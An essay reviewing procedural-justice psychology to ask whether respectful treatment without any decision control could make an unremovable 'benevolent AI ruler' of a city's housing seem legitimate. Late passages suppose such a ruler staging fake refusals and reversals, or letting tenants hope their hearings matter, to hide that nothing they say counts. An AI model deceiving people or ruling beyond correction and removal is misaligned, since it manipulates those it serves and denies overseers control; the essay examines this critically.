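# Whether Respect Without Decision Control Could Legitimate a Benevolent AI Ruler

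## Two explanations of why fair procedure matters, and a ruler that separates them

Procedural justice is the field of psychology that studies how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, as opposed to what the decision gives them. Since the 1970s, researchers have found in courts, workplaces and encounters with the police that people care a great deal about how decisions are made, and that they accept bad outcomes more readily when they think the process was fair. Psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is that a fair procedure gives people some influence over the result. Another is that it shows them that their group values them as members. Human authorities often offer influence and respect together, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, but we can imagine an AI ruler that offers only respect.

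Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its public housing. It turns down a woman's request for a larger flat, and she asks for a hearing. The system greets her politely, lets her talk for as long as she likes and asks about her son's asthma, although it already has his medical records. It explains in terms she can follow why another family comes first, and it applies the same rules to her as to everyone else. But nothing she says will change the decision, no court or council can reverse it, and no election can remove the system. The system is a benevolent AI ruler, meaning a hypothetical AI that has final authority and treats people well, but that they cannot influence, overrule or remove. Would she feel that it was entitled to decide, and would she be right?

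### Influence over the outcome

The older account, the control model, comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who published a book of experiments in 1975 and an article, "A Theory of Procedure", in 1978. They sorted procedures by who has decision control and who has process control. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes decision control as the power to dictate the outcome, including the power to veto or reverse it, and process control as control over the information on which the decision will rest. Later writers often call process control "voice", by which they usually mean something slightly narrower, the opportunity to state one's views to the decision-maker.

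Suppose two neighbours go to court over a fence. Under the adversarial system of the United States or England, each side gathers its own evidence and argues its own case, and the judge rules. The neighbours have plenty of voice but no decision control. In an idealised inquisitorial court, closer to those of continental Europe, the judge both gathers the evidence and rules, and hears from the neighbours when the judge sees fit, so they have little of either. If they go to a mediator instead, they give up some control over the process, but each can still refuse the deal.

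Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and various ways of settling them, described without words like "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports the two researchers' explanation, which is that people want good outcomes, and if they have to let somebody else decide, the next best thing is control over what that person hears.

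In *Procedure*, Thibaut and Walker, with LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, predicted that the more a procedure left the evidence to the disputants and the decision to a third party, the more people would like it. They did not think that everyone wants to be judge in their own case. In an earlier study by the same team, bargaining, which leaves everything to the disputants, ranked last of five procedures. That study also gave some support to the idea that people value procedures for what they can get out of them. Students whom the evidence favoured liked strong third-party control more than students whom it hurt did, although the overall rankings were much the same in every role.

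So under the control model, the woman can object to the housing system because nothing she says can affect its decision, which makes her voice worthless as a tool. She can't object merely because the system has the last word, since a judge has that too.

Thibaut and Walker did accept autocratic procedures for some disputes. Their 1978 article separated disputes about truth, where everyone gains from the correct answer, from conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They thought an inquisitor suited scientific questions, but they classed every legal case as a conflict of interest. Sevier's experiments suggest that the public classifies some legal cases differently. People saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a matter of truth, and they were readier to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure matched the purpose of the dispute. If that carries over to an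 AI ruler, people might accept one they cannot influence as legitimate on questions of fact, such as whether a building is safe. The same reasoning would not extend to conflicts of interest, such as who gets the flat.

### What treatment tells people about themselves

A New Jersey programme from the 1980s produced a puzzling result for the control model. To relieve its courts, the state sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration, a short informal hearing before a third party. Officials expected fewer trials, but few of these cases had ever gone to trial. Instead, private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%. When MacCoun and his collaborators surveyed the litigants, both sides rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. Some of them surely hoped that telling it would help them win, but that ranking is still odd if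 they cared about procedure only as a route to a result.

In 1988, E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation, the group-value model. In 1992 they extended it from decision procedures to authorities in general, producing the relational model. According to this model, people do better in groups than alone, but living in a group means letting others make decisions, and those others may exploit or exclude them. People therefore look to the behaviour of authorities for evidence of where they stand in the group.

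They look for three signals. Neutrality means deciding from facts and consistent rules, without bias. Trustworthiness means that the authority seems to have good intentions toward the people it decides about. Standing is a person's recognized worth as a member of the group, signaled by respectful, dignified treatment. The terms vary between papers. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) use "benevolence" for trustworthiness and "status recognition" for standing, and Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, use nearly the same labels. Standing was the new idea, as an earlier list of fairness criteria already included the other two.

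Huo and Binning (2008), in *Why the Psychological Experience of Respect Matters in Group Life*, argue that people presume authorities reflect the group's views because the group gives them their power. People can therefore take one official's manners as a sign of what the whole group thinks. A housing clerk's rudeness, for example, hurts because it seems to come from the town. It is far from obvious that courtesy from a machine the town cannot dismiss comes from the town in the same way.

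Tyler, Peter Degoey and Heather Smith tested the model in *Understanding Why the Justice of Group Procedures Matters* (1996). They proposed that people take fair procedures as a sign that they are respected members of the group and that the group is worth being proud of. In all four settings they studied (families, workplaces, a university and the US Supreme Court), people who thought an authority had treated them fairly also tended to feel that other group members respected them. The data fitted a chain in which treatment affects felt respect, which in turn affects attitudes toward the group and self-esteem.

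These findings also fit other causal explanations. Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998), in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, pointed out that research of this kind had been largely correlational, and that people's sense of their own worth might affect how they remember being treated. Studies of behaviour help a little. In federal courts in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an arbitrator's award were more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). MacCoun, who reports these figures, warns against treating such comparisons as a contest between the variables, because the results depend on how well researchers measured each variable and how much it varied.

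Respect also has distinct parts. *Testing an Integrative Model of Respect* (Huo, Binning and Molina, 2009) surveyed 1,377 students at two Los Angeles high schools and distinguished feeling valued by the school from feeling liked there. Feeling valued predicted engagement with the school, while feeling liked mattered more for personal well-being. A ruler that made people feel liked but not valued might therefore improve their well-being without winning much of their support.

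### Four authorities

Crossing respect with openness to influence gives four authorities. "Open" means that what people say or do can change the decision.

| Authority | Example | Prediction from the control model | Prediction from the relational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, open | A courteous judge who weighs each side's evidence | People judge it fair | People judge it fair |
| Respectful, closed | The benevolent AI ruler | People judge it unfair | People may judge it fair |
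| Disrespectful, open | A rude official who gives way to a good argument | People judge it fair | People judge it unfair |
| Disrespectful, closed | A rude official who has already decided | People judge it unfair | People judge it unfair |

The second row includes the word "may" because the relational model does not entail that people can do without control. Huo, Smith and colleagues write that people care more about relational issues than instrumental ones when they evaluate authorities, which leaves room for caring about both. People could even reject the ruler for relational reasons. Someone who reads a hearing for signs of their standing could take a hearing that cannot change anything as a sign that their standing is very low.

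The 1996 study also did not test anything quite like the ruler. Two of its four settings involved authorities that are hard to remove, since children cannot dismiss their parents and Americans cannot vote out a Supreme Court justice. But children pester their parents and eventually leave home, and Congress can impeach a justice. The claim that respect is enough without control is therefore an inference from the finding that respect matters apart from outcomes, and it needs its own cases to support it.

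Those cases are hard to find, because ordinary voice might always influence the decision. Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness*, put 119 undergraduates into apparent conflicts with one another. The students judged a procedure fairer when it gave them more process control, whether or not the decision was binding. Voice therefore mattered even to people who could not refuse the result. A defender of the control model can reply that they still hoped to influence it. Answering that reply requires an experiment in which people speak after the decision is fixed, and a 1990 goal-setting study was such an experiment.

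Signals of trust, neutrality and standing can matter to people for relational reasons or because of what they expect to receive. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* describes two studies, one in El Salvador and one in the United States, of whether expected benefits explain part of the signals' effect. In the Salvadoran data, the signals mattered for both reasons. The woman in the housing office might accept the system because its politeness suggests she will get a flat next year. If so, her acceptance is no evidence that she has stopped caring about outcomes.

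Timing may matter as well. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) tried to reconcile the two accounts and, according to MacCoun, found that before a decision people preferred the procedure that looked likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards they judged it by how well the people running it had treated them. A city's residents could therefore vote against the housing system and, a year after getting it anyway, tell pollsters they were content. Tyler and colleagues favour the later judgment because they think people overestimate their own self-interest in advance. MacCoun suspects that some of the later contentment comes from people accepting what they can no longer change. That suspicion is hard to dismiss when nobody can remove the ruler.

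### Feeling entitled to rule and being entitled to rule

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is the authority's moral right to rule, whatever people believe. The psychological research provides direct evidence only about perceived legitimacy. Tyler has written more than once that his research does not settle whether people ought to defer to the law or be as satisfied with it as they are.

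MacCoun tells a story that shows how much the two can differ. Attorneys in an injury case had worked out a settlement before a judge, with no clients in the room. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. Unlike the woman in the housing office, she could have refused. The ceremony seems to have satisfied her, although her testimony did not change the terms. But her satisfaction doesn't establish whether the judge treated her well.

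In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that anyone who justifies power must explain what it is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it. Good results answer only the first question. Even if the housing system gives each flat to the family that needs it most, residents can still ask how the holder uses this power and who the holder is.

Respect belongs mainly under "how". Lazar's standards there include treating like cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand and following due process, and the housing system does well on these. Control bears on "by whom". Lazar holds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from them. Even perfectly respectful treatment does not supply that authority. His reason is that one party's power over another makes their relation unequal, however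 kindly the stronger one behaves. This is close to the republican idea of domination, which means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere. He allows that enough good might override the objection, but denies that good ends alone can fully resolve it.

Lazar also puts contestation, review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct under "how". A ruler that nobody can overrule or remove fails that part of the test, so respect meets only part of the "how" requirement.

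### What "benevolent" takes for granted

Calling the ruler benevolent assumes a good deal, nearly all of it in the ruler's favour. It assumes that the system's aims are good and will stay good, although by definition nobody could correct them if they changed. It also assumes that no company or official secretly controls the system, because the residents would then really be subject to that company or official.

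It also assumes that people can tell that the ruler means well. In the relational model, trustworthiness is a perception, so a well-meaning ruler that everyone doubts would fail to send the signal. If people are sure of its goodwill, they may want less of a say. MacCoun describes experiments in which voice affected people's judgments less when they already knew whether an authority was trustworthy. The effect seldom vanished, but it shrank even when they knew the authority was untrustworthy, so the reduction seems to come from knowing rather than from trusting the authority.

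Being neutral can also conflict with being impossible to influence. An authority that decides from the facts should change its decision when someone brings it a new relevant fact. The housing system avoids this conflict only because it already has the boy's medical records and every other relevant fact. If the ruler knew less, a citizen who corrected an error would influence its decision, and it would not be neutral if it ignored the correction.

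Finally, goodwill toward everyone does not settle who gets what. If two families want the same flat, a benevolent ruler still has to choose between the one with an asthmatic child and the one with a grandmother who cannot climb stairs. This is a conflict of interest in Thibaut and Walker's sense, because the parties will not agree that any one answer is correct. The ruler has to apply some view about whose need weighs more, and the people who live under that view have no way to change it.

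## An experiment in which people spoke after the decision was fixed

The woman in the housing office gets her hearing only after the system has turned her down. Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick studied a milder case in *Influence of Voice on Satisfaction With Leaders* (1985). They found that people valued the chance to put their case whether or not the outcome favoured them, even where speaking was unlikely to change anything. They called valuing expression for its own sake the value-expressive effect. This finding did not fully refute the control model, because a defendant with one chance in twenty of persuading the judge still has a practical reason to speak.

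Lind, Kanfer and Earley tried to fill that gap in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 male undergraduates a scheduling task, for which an experimenter set a work goal. Some had no say about the goal. Others gave their opinion before the experimenter set it. The experimenter told the rest that the goal was final and then asked what they thought of it.

Students rated the procedure's fairness on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.43 among those with no voice, 3.15 among those who spoke after the decision, and 3.70 among those who spoke before it. Speaking before the decision therefore raised the rating by 1.27 points, and speaking afterward, when it could change nothing, raised it by 0.72, about 57% as much. If people want voice only as a way to get results, and the students believed what the experimenter told them, speaking afterward should not have raised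 the rating at all.

The 0.72 is at best a rough measure of the value of respect, and the other 0.55 is at best a rough measure of the value of influence. Some of the 0.55 may also reflect respect, because asking for someone's opinion before deciding is more polite than asking afterwards. And if the students did not quite believe that the goal was final, some of the 0.72 may reflect influence.

The average rating of 3.15 is barely above the middle of the scale, so powerless voice raised the students' view of the procedure only from somewhat unfair to roughly neutral.

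The 1990 experiment supported the value-expressive effect with evidence from a case where the authority had ruled out influence. Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick were right that people value speaking even when it won't help them. But influence mattered more than their finding had suggested, since students gave clearly higher ratings when they spoke in time to affect the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley concluded that people want voice both to express their views and to influence the outcome.

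### Feeling in control of a settled decision

The researchers also asked the students how much control they felt they had. Students who spoke after the decision reported more control than students who never spoke, although neither group had any.

Perceived control accounted for most of the effect, but not all of it. The differences in voice explained 19% of the variance in students' fairness ratings. When the researchers adjusted for perceived control, the figure fell to 3%.

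Even the last 3% is hard to interpret. A questionnaire measures a feeling like control imperfectly, and adjusting for an imperfect measure usually removes too little, so a better measure might have removed the rest. Or the adjustment may have removed too much, because a student who liked the experimenter might give generous answers to every question, including the one about control.

The students' sense of control has two possible readings. On the illusion reading, they thought that speaking might still make a difference, and so rated the procedure as fairer. On the inclusion reading, being asked made them feel that they counted, and people who feel that they count tend to report some control. In that case, the students need not have believed that they could change the decision.

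### Evidence for an illusion

On the illusion reading, the students wrongly believed they could still affect the decision. That mistake would be understandable, because people often change decisions they have called final. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite earlier work by Shapiro and Brett showing that participants who speak after a decision often think they may still affect the outcome, and therefore doubt that experiments of this kind are conclusive. MacCoun also points to a well-known review by Taylor and Brown, who concluded that an exaggerated sense of control is normal in healthy people.

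Hildreth and colleagues tested an idea close to the illusion reading. They had 129 undergraduates list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that the experimenters were skipping that step, and wrote about their home towns instead. Since exactly half would win, giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances. Yet students who had made their case were more confident of winning, by about half a standard deviation.

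They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Voice seems to have raised hopes and fairness ratings separately, since across the whole sample, students' confidence of winning was almost uncorrelated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a correlation of 0.035).

That counts against the simplest version of the illusion reading, in which people call a procedure fair because they expect to win. It doesn't rule out the reading altogether, because someone can feel in control of a contest they expect to lose. These students also spoke before anyone had judged their work, so they had no reason to think their words were useless.

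The illusion of control may be less common than is often believed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether having a choice creates this illusion. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it actually made that outcome more likely. The exceptions occurred because some participants already believed that identical options were different and chose accordingly, not because having a choice created the illusion.

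Picking an option is quite different from arguing with a person, so these experiments can't settle what happened in 1990. But they do suggest a more modest version of the illusion reading. Perhaps some students arrived believing that experimenters can relent, and speaking didn't fool anyone. An invitation to comment on a supposedly final goal would give such students a reason to wonder how final it was.

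### Evidence for inclusion

Hildreth and colleagues ran a second study, with 355 participants, that is relevant to the inclusion reading. This time they also measured how valued the experiment had made people feel and whether they thought the experimenter cared about them. They compared people who had voice with two groups who did not, one told it was missing a normal opportunity and one told nothing about it.

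Feeling valued helped to explain why people who were allowed to speak gave higher fairness ratings than people who knew they had been refused the chance. It did not explain the difference between those who spoke and people who had never heard of the opportunity. Expecting to win explained neither difference. The clearest relational effect therefore came from the comparison with people who were openly refused, and some of it may have been due to the hurt of being refused rather than the pleasure of being heard.

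The questions about feeling valued and about the procedure's fairness also overlapped, which may account for part of the 0.67 correlation between them. One fairness question was about how fairly the experimenters had treated people, and someone who felt that the experimenter cared about them would naturally answer it favorably.

If the inclusion reading is right, people's reactions should depend on who asks for their views. Platow, Eggins and colleagues, in *Two experimental tests of relational models of procedural justice* (2013), studied authorities who let people speak when speaking could not affect the decision. In a laboratory experiment in Australia, the authority came from either the participants' own university or another one. In an experiment in India, participants read about an authority of their own religion or a different one. In both, participants rated the authority from their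 own group as more respectful and fairer. In India, they also said they were less likely to protest after such a hearing if the authority shared their religion.

This is some of the better evidence for the inclusion reading, because the illusion reading gives no obvious reason for group membership to matter. A defender of the illusion reading could reply that people may expect an authority from their own group to be softer, and so think its "final" decision is less final.

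*Non-instrumental voice and extra-role behaviour* (Platow, Filardo and colleagues, 2006) reports two earlier experiments in which people who had powerless voice later did more beyond what their role required than people who had none. Powerless voice can therefore affect conduct as well as questionnaire answers. But when the second experiment tested why, judgments of fairness explained the effect, while feeling respected by the group or identifying with it did not. If powerless voice works by showing people that they belong, those feelings should have played a part.

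Another possibility is that people just like having their say. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which people appraised their own written work after being promised different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Those who appreciated the opportunity more also thought the process more just. That fits the value-expressive effect, but a person can enjoy expressing a view without learning anything about their standing in the group.

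### Why the 1990 data cannot decide

Both the illusion reading and the inclusion reading predict a drop, so the fall from 19% to 3% does not show that perceived control caused the fairness ratings. Being asked may have made students feel included, and that feeling may have raised both their sense of control and their fairness ratings. The two answers would then rise together, and adjusting for one would remove much of the effect on the other, even if neither caused the other.

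Medicine has the same problem. Flu causes both fever and aching muscles. If a doctor compares people with and without flu and adjusts for temperature, much of the difference in aching may disappear, but this would not show that the fever caused the aching.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley assigned students to different kinds of voice, so they could conclude that voice caused the higher ratings. They measured the students' sense of control but did not vary it, and the measurement cannot show whether a student who reported some control meant "I might have changed his mind" or "he treated me as someone worth asking".

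A better test would separate the effect of being listened to from the effect of believing one can change the goal. Before the students arrive, an experimenter could seal the written goal in an envelope and give it to a third person, so that nobody could think it was still open. Half of the students who speak could then talk to someone who listens closely, and the other half to someone who plainly does not care. If those with a good listener still rated the procedure higher than students who never spoke, while reporting no belief that they could change the goal, that result would seriously weaken the illusion reading.

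The answer matters for the benevolent AI ruler because its decisions really are final. If the 0.72 points came from doubts about finality, an honest ruler would have to remove those doubts and would lose the benefit. A ruler that let people go on hoping would keep the benefit by misleading them, which is a version of the social psychologist Ronald Cohen's worry about deceptive voice. If the 0.72 points came from feeling included, the ruler could be truthful about its power and still gain something by listening, provided that being heard by a machine makes people feel included.

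### From a work goal to a housing office

The students had very little at stake. A work goal that seems too high might annoy them for an hour, whereas the woman in the housing office may spend years in a flat that is bad for her son's lungs. On the whole, people still care about courtesy when the outcome matters that much. Casper, Tyler and Fisher, in *Procedural justice in felony cases* (1988), reanalysed data on people facing felony charges in three cities and found that fair procedure had an important effect on their satisfaction. MacCoun reports that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies and found that procedure typically matters more when people get a bad outcome than a good one.

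But this is evidence about fair procedure in general. A felony defendant can plead, bargain and call witnesses, any of which might change the outcome. The felony study does not conclude that speaking without any influence would comfort someone facing prison. Procedure may also matter less to people who are already certain of the right outcome. MacCoun describes experiments by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent judged a conviction unfair however well the trial was conducted. A tenant who is certain that her child needs the larger flat may likewise think a refusal unfair, however politely she is treated.

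The students also commented on only one goal and then did one task, so they had no chance to notice that speaking never changed anything. Residents of the city would have many hearings. If the illusion reading is right, the benefit should shrink as they learn that speaking has no effect, and they could become resentful, which psychologists call the frustration effect.

It probably also mattered that the experimenter was human. A student could imagine him feeling awkward about an unreasonable goal, or bending the rules a little. People might be more likely to believe a machine that said its decision was final. Their illusion of influence would then be weaker, and any remaining benefit would have to come from feeling included. They might also think the machine asked for their opinions only because it was programmed to, in which case they wouldn't feel included either.

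The experimenter also came from the students' own university, which the experiments in Australia and India suggest was an advantage. Platow, Brewer and Eggins observe in *Authorities' knowledge of shared group membership and its effects* that researchers assume voice makes people feel respected mainly, if not only, when the authority belongs to their own group. An AI ruler would not start with that advantage. All the students were men. MacCoun reports that voice matters more to people who dislike large differences in power, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico.

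The hardest step in applying the experiment to the woman's case is getting from fairness to legitimacy. The students rated how fairly someone had set a work goal, and they already accepted that experimenters set tasks. The woman is asking whether the housing system is entitled to decide at all. Researchers have argued about how the two judgments are connected. Using a national survey from 1987, James Gibson found that people who thought procedures were fair also tended to think the authority was legitimate (a correlation of 0.42), and that people who thought it was legitimate were more likely to accept its decisions (0.15). Fairness had almost no direct link to acceptance (0.05). Gibson took this to mean that believing an authority is legitimate leads people to see its procedures as fair, not the other way round.

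Tyler and Rasinski replied that the numbers fitted their view equally well. If fairness produces legitimacy and legitimacy produces acceptance, the link between fairness and acceptance should be about 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06, which is very close to what Gibson found. MacCoun thinks the influence almost certainly runs both ways.

If the students already accepted the experimenter's authority, they may have been more inclined to call his procedure fair. That wouldn't explain the 0.72-point difference, since the students with no voice would have accepted his authority too, but it could have raised everyone's ratings, including the 3.15. A ruler whose right to decide is disputed from the start might get a similar gain from listening and still be rated below the middle of the scale.

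## When people learn that speaking changes nothing

The woman in the housing office might apply for a larger flat every year until her son is grown, and each year get a courteous hearing and a refusal. If being heard without any control over the decision makes a procedure feel fairer only the first time or two, it won't do much to legitimate a ruler that governs for decades.

In 1977, the psychologist Robert Folger published an early experiment on repeated decisions. Participants played workers whose manager set their pay over a series of rounds. Only some workers could tell the manager what they thought they should earn. For some the pay stayed unfairly low throughout, while for others it started low and rose. Workers whose pay was rising responded well to having a voice, perhaps because they took each rise as a sign that the manager had listened. But when the pay never improved, workers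 who had spoken up could end up more resentful than those who had never had the chance, a result known as the frustration effect.

In a 1979 study by Folger and three colleagues, participants who had a voice were more satisfied with an unfair payment than those who didn't, as long as they knew nothing of their peers' opinions. When they learned that a peer also considered the payment unfair, voice no longer increased satisfaction and could reduce it. Signs that the decision-maker is biased can have the same effect. Peer agreement probably matters because people who haven't heard anyone else complain can suppose that the decision-maker knew something they didn't. That is harder to believe once someone else shares the complaint, and having spoken then makes the result look worse because the decision-maker heard the objection and went ahead anyway.

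Tenants also talk to each other, and they would learn much faster together than alone. Say that an ordinary housing officer reverses one refusal in ten after a hearing. A tenant who has lost five hearings in a row has little reason to be suspicious, because that would happen about 59% of the time with such an officer. But the chance that a hundred tenants with one hearing each would all lose is about 1 in 38,000.

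Lind and Tyler, in their 1988 book on procedural justice, thought that the frustration effect was rare. They argued that voice backfires only when the bias is blatant, and otherwise makes people feel more fairly treated even if they lose. This gives the benevolent AI ruler limited help, because even though the ruler is not biased, a tenant can't easily tell a neutral system that keeps refusing her for good reasons from one that is biased against people like her. And without suspecting bias, the hundred tenants could still learn that speaking changes nothing by counting how often it had changed a decision.

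### Asking for views and ignoring them

Workplace researchers use the term "pseudo voice" for when managers ask for employees' views with no intention of considering them. Suggestion boxes and staff satisfaction surveys are common examples. An operator at a textile printing factory complained that "it's already been agreed upon before they even ask your opinion". An appeal to a human reviewer who never overturns the machine's decisions would be much the same.

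To study the effects of pseudo voice, researchers surveyed 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare company. Employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Those with more opportunity generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker the more they thought their manager ignored them. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict. The researchers concluded that pseudo voice makes people speak up less and then clash with their colleagues, who are safer targets than their manager.

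The data don't quite support that. The researchers compared employees who felt heard with employees who felt ignored, whereas the frustration effect is a difference between people who felt ignored and people who were never asked. They found that the benefit of voice faded as employees felt more disregarded. Having the opportunity to speak predicted less conflict, through employees actually speaking up, only among those who rated their manager's disregard below about 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Above that there was no reliable benefit, which is not the same as harm. The study was also a single survey, so conflict within teams may have made people speak up less, rather than the other way round.

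More worrying, the fourteen managers who rated how far they disregarded their staff's input averaged 2.50, while the employees' ratings averaged 2.08. The sample is small, but if the difference is real, managers ignored their staff slightly more than the staff noticed. The researchers accept that pretending to listen could bring all the usual benefits of voice if employees do not detect it. They expect the pretence to work for a single decision but fail when decisions recur, because employees notice that what they say changes nothing.

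Ronald Cohen had raised the moral problem with this in 1985. He worried that voice can make an unfair procedure feel fair. Where managers and workers have opposed interests, a hearing without any decision control may lead workers to accept an arrangement that still serves the managers, and their satisfaction then helps to keep it in place. On this view, a finding that powerless voice raises fairness ratings is troubling because it shows how easily an authority can gain consent.

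The frustration effect gives people some protection against what Cohen feared. Workers who see through a sham get angry, and can then strike, quit or vote for a different union. Under a ruler that nobody can overrule or remove, people might still get angry, but they would have no way to change the procedure that angered them.

A machine that handled every case in the city could also keep tenants from finding out that their hearings changed nothing. It could first refuse some families it had already decided to accept, then reverse those refusals after their hearings. Tenants would see about the normal number of successes, but nothing anyone said would have affected them. A human manager would struggle to maintain this deception across thousands of cases. A ruler that did this would be hard to call benevolent, but one that cared only about people's contentment might see nothing wrong with it.

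### Why fair treatment softens a refusal

Fair treatment generally matters most to people who lose, which may seem odd if losing repeatedly can sour people on having a voice. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, found this pattern in courts, workplaces and laboratories. People who get what they want react fairly well whether or not the procedure was fair, but those who lose react much worse if it was unfair. In an experiment by Jerald Greenberg that they discuss, students did a clerical task and then had a chance to steal money. They stole the most when the experimenter had both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

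A study of a year-long pay freeze at a factory shows that fair treatment can keep financial harm from reducing employees' trust. Half of the employees in the study attended workshops where they learned that senior managers had tried to take their concerns into account, had applied the freeze impartially and were being straightforward about the facts. These employees' trust in the company was unrelated to how much the freeze hurt them financially. Among the other employees, those who were hurt more had less trust in the company.

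So it matters why fair treatment has this effect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld set out several explanations, one of which comes from the control model. People tolerate a bad result now if they expect better ones later, and a fair procedure gives them reason to expect them. The factory's employees may have thought that a company that handled a pay freeze decently would raise their pay when it could. If this is the whole explanation, the effect should wear off over time, because a tenant who has waited eight years for a better result has evidence that it isn't coming.

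Another explanation, from the group-value model, is that fair treatment meets people's need for self-esteem and a secure identity, so the material result matters less to them. This effect could last through any number of refusals, provided each hearing still feels like a sign of respect. The two explanations therefore agree about the first refusal but make different predictions about the eighth. Most of the evidence that Brockner and Wiesenfeld review concerns reactions to a single event, such as a verdict, a layoff or a rejected job application, so it can't settle which prediction is right.

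Folger's later theory holds that people resent a bad result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good reason to accept the one they got. Procedures that ignore people's input usually give them no such reason. But a clear explanation can also justify a result, and in several experiments it reduced resentment. The housing system explains its decisions well, so it might avoid some resentment without giving the woman any influence, but its explanation would still have to convince her after she talked with the neighbours.

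Fair procedures can also hurt the people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair procedures made results matter more, not less, when researchers measured how people felt about themselves. Experiments by Holly Schroth and Pri Shah found the same effect on students' self-esteem, presumably because someone who fails a fair test can't blame the test. A refusal from a perfectly neutral machine might be harder to dismiss than one from an official known to be lazy. This would matter less for housing, where the system assesses need, than for jobs or university places, where it assesses merit.

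### A garment factory and a confident leader

Speaking after a decision can matter when people have money at stake. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2017), in *More Money, More Problems?*, studied an Indian garment firm where more workers quit after a scheduled pay rise. The further the rise was from what workers had expected, the more likely they were to leave. Just after the rise, the researchers surveyed a randomly chosen group of workers, asking for feedback on their working conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. The survey removed almost all of the extra quitting.

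This is stronger evidence than a fairness rating, because workers give something up when they quit. It is also good evidence for respect without control over the pay rise, which the firm had already set. But the survey also covered conditions and supervisors, and workers could reasonably hope that the firm would act on those. The firm also ran the survey only once. If it had sent the same survey after every disappointing rise and changed nothing, it might have got the result that Folger got.

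How people react to speaking after a decision also depends on how confident their leader is. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that varied the leader's confidence and whether participants spoke before or after the decision. When the leader was confident, participants who spoke afterwards had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw than those who spoke beforehand. Speaking afterwards had no such effect when the leader was low in confidence. The negative emotions helped to explain the willingness to withdraw.

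One possible reason is that a confident leader looks able to act on what people say, so ignoring them seems like a choice, while an unsure leader who listens may seem decent. Whatever the reason, the result is unwelcome for an AI ruler, which has final authority over everything and would probably come across as confident. It could express doubts about its decisions, but a tenant might find it even worse to hear that the system isn't sure and won't reconsider. The penalty is for speaking late rather than early, so it doesn't show that people under a confident leader would be happier with no hearing at all.

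### People who accept large differences in power

An AI ruler might seem likely to do best among people who are comfortable with strong authority. Psychologists measure this attitude as power distance. People low in power distance want leaders to consult them and think it right to criticize those in charge, while people high in power distance prefer autocratic leaders and dislike criticism from below.

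*Cultural Values and Authority Relations* (Tyler, Lind and Huo, 2000) reports four studies of how this attitude affects people's reactions to authorities. In two, students in the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and Japan recalled a real dispute. In the other two, employees in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States described a recent experience with a supervisor. The researchers measured each person's power distance instead of inferring it from their country. They then estimated how much people's reactions depended on how the authority had treated them and how much on whether they got what they wanted.

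In all four studies, treatment mattered more to people low in power distance than to people high in it. Among the American employees, the standardized weights for accepting a supervisor's decision were 0.71 for treatment and 0.22 for outcomes in the low group, and 0.31 and 0.59 in the high group. The employees in Hong Kong and Germany showed a similar but smaller difference. The evidence that people high in power distance care more about outcomes is weaker, since that difference was statistically reliable in only two studies. In one of those two, outcomes had almost no correlation with how either group rated the authority.

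These results create a difficulty for any ruler that hopes to win people over by courtesy. Courtesy most affects people who think leaders should consult them and tolerate disagreement, so these people are also likely to object most to a ruler that never changes its mind. People who would tolerate such a ruler more readily care less about its manners and may judge it largely by what they get. Tyler and colleagues point out that an authority can treat everybody respectfully but can seldom give everybody what they want. A ruler with 500 flats for 2,000 applicants, for example, would have trouble satisfying applicants who care mostly about getting one.

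The researchers propose that treatment matters more to people low in power distance because they see authorities as more like themselves and feel a personal bond with them. If so, the same people might care less about treatment from a machine they feel no such bond with.

### A candid ruler and a pretending one

An AI ruler could tell the woman before she speaks that nothing she says will affect the decision, or it could let her think that what she says might. The evidence has different implications for these two cases.

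The research on pseudo voice applies to the pretending ruler, and Cohen's worry applies to it most strongly. Such a ruler would probably do better at first because it would benefit from the raised hopes that Hildreth and colleagues found, but it would also set people up for a bigger disappointment each time. Folger's workers were in roughly this position, since they could reasonably hope that the manager would listen and then learned from their low pay that the manager had not.

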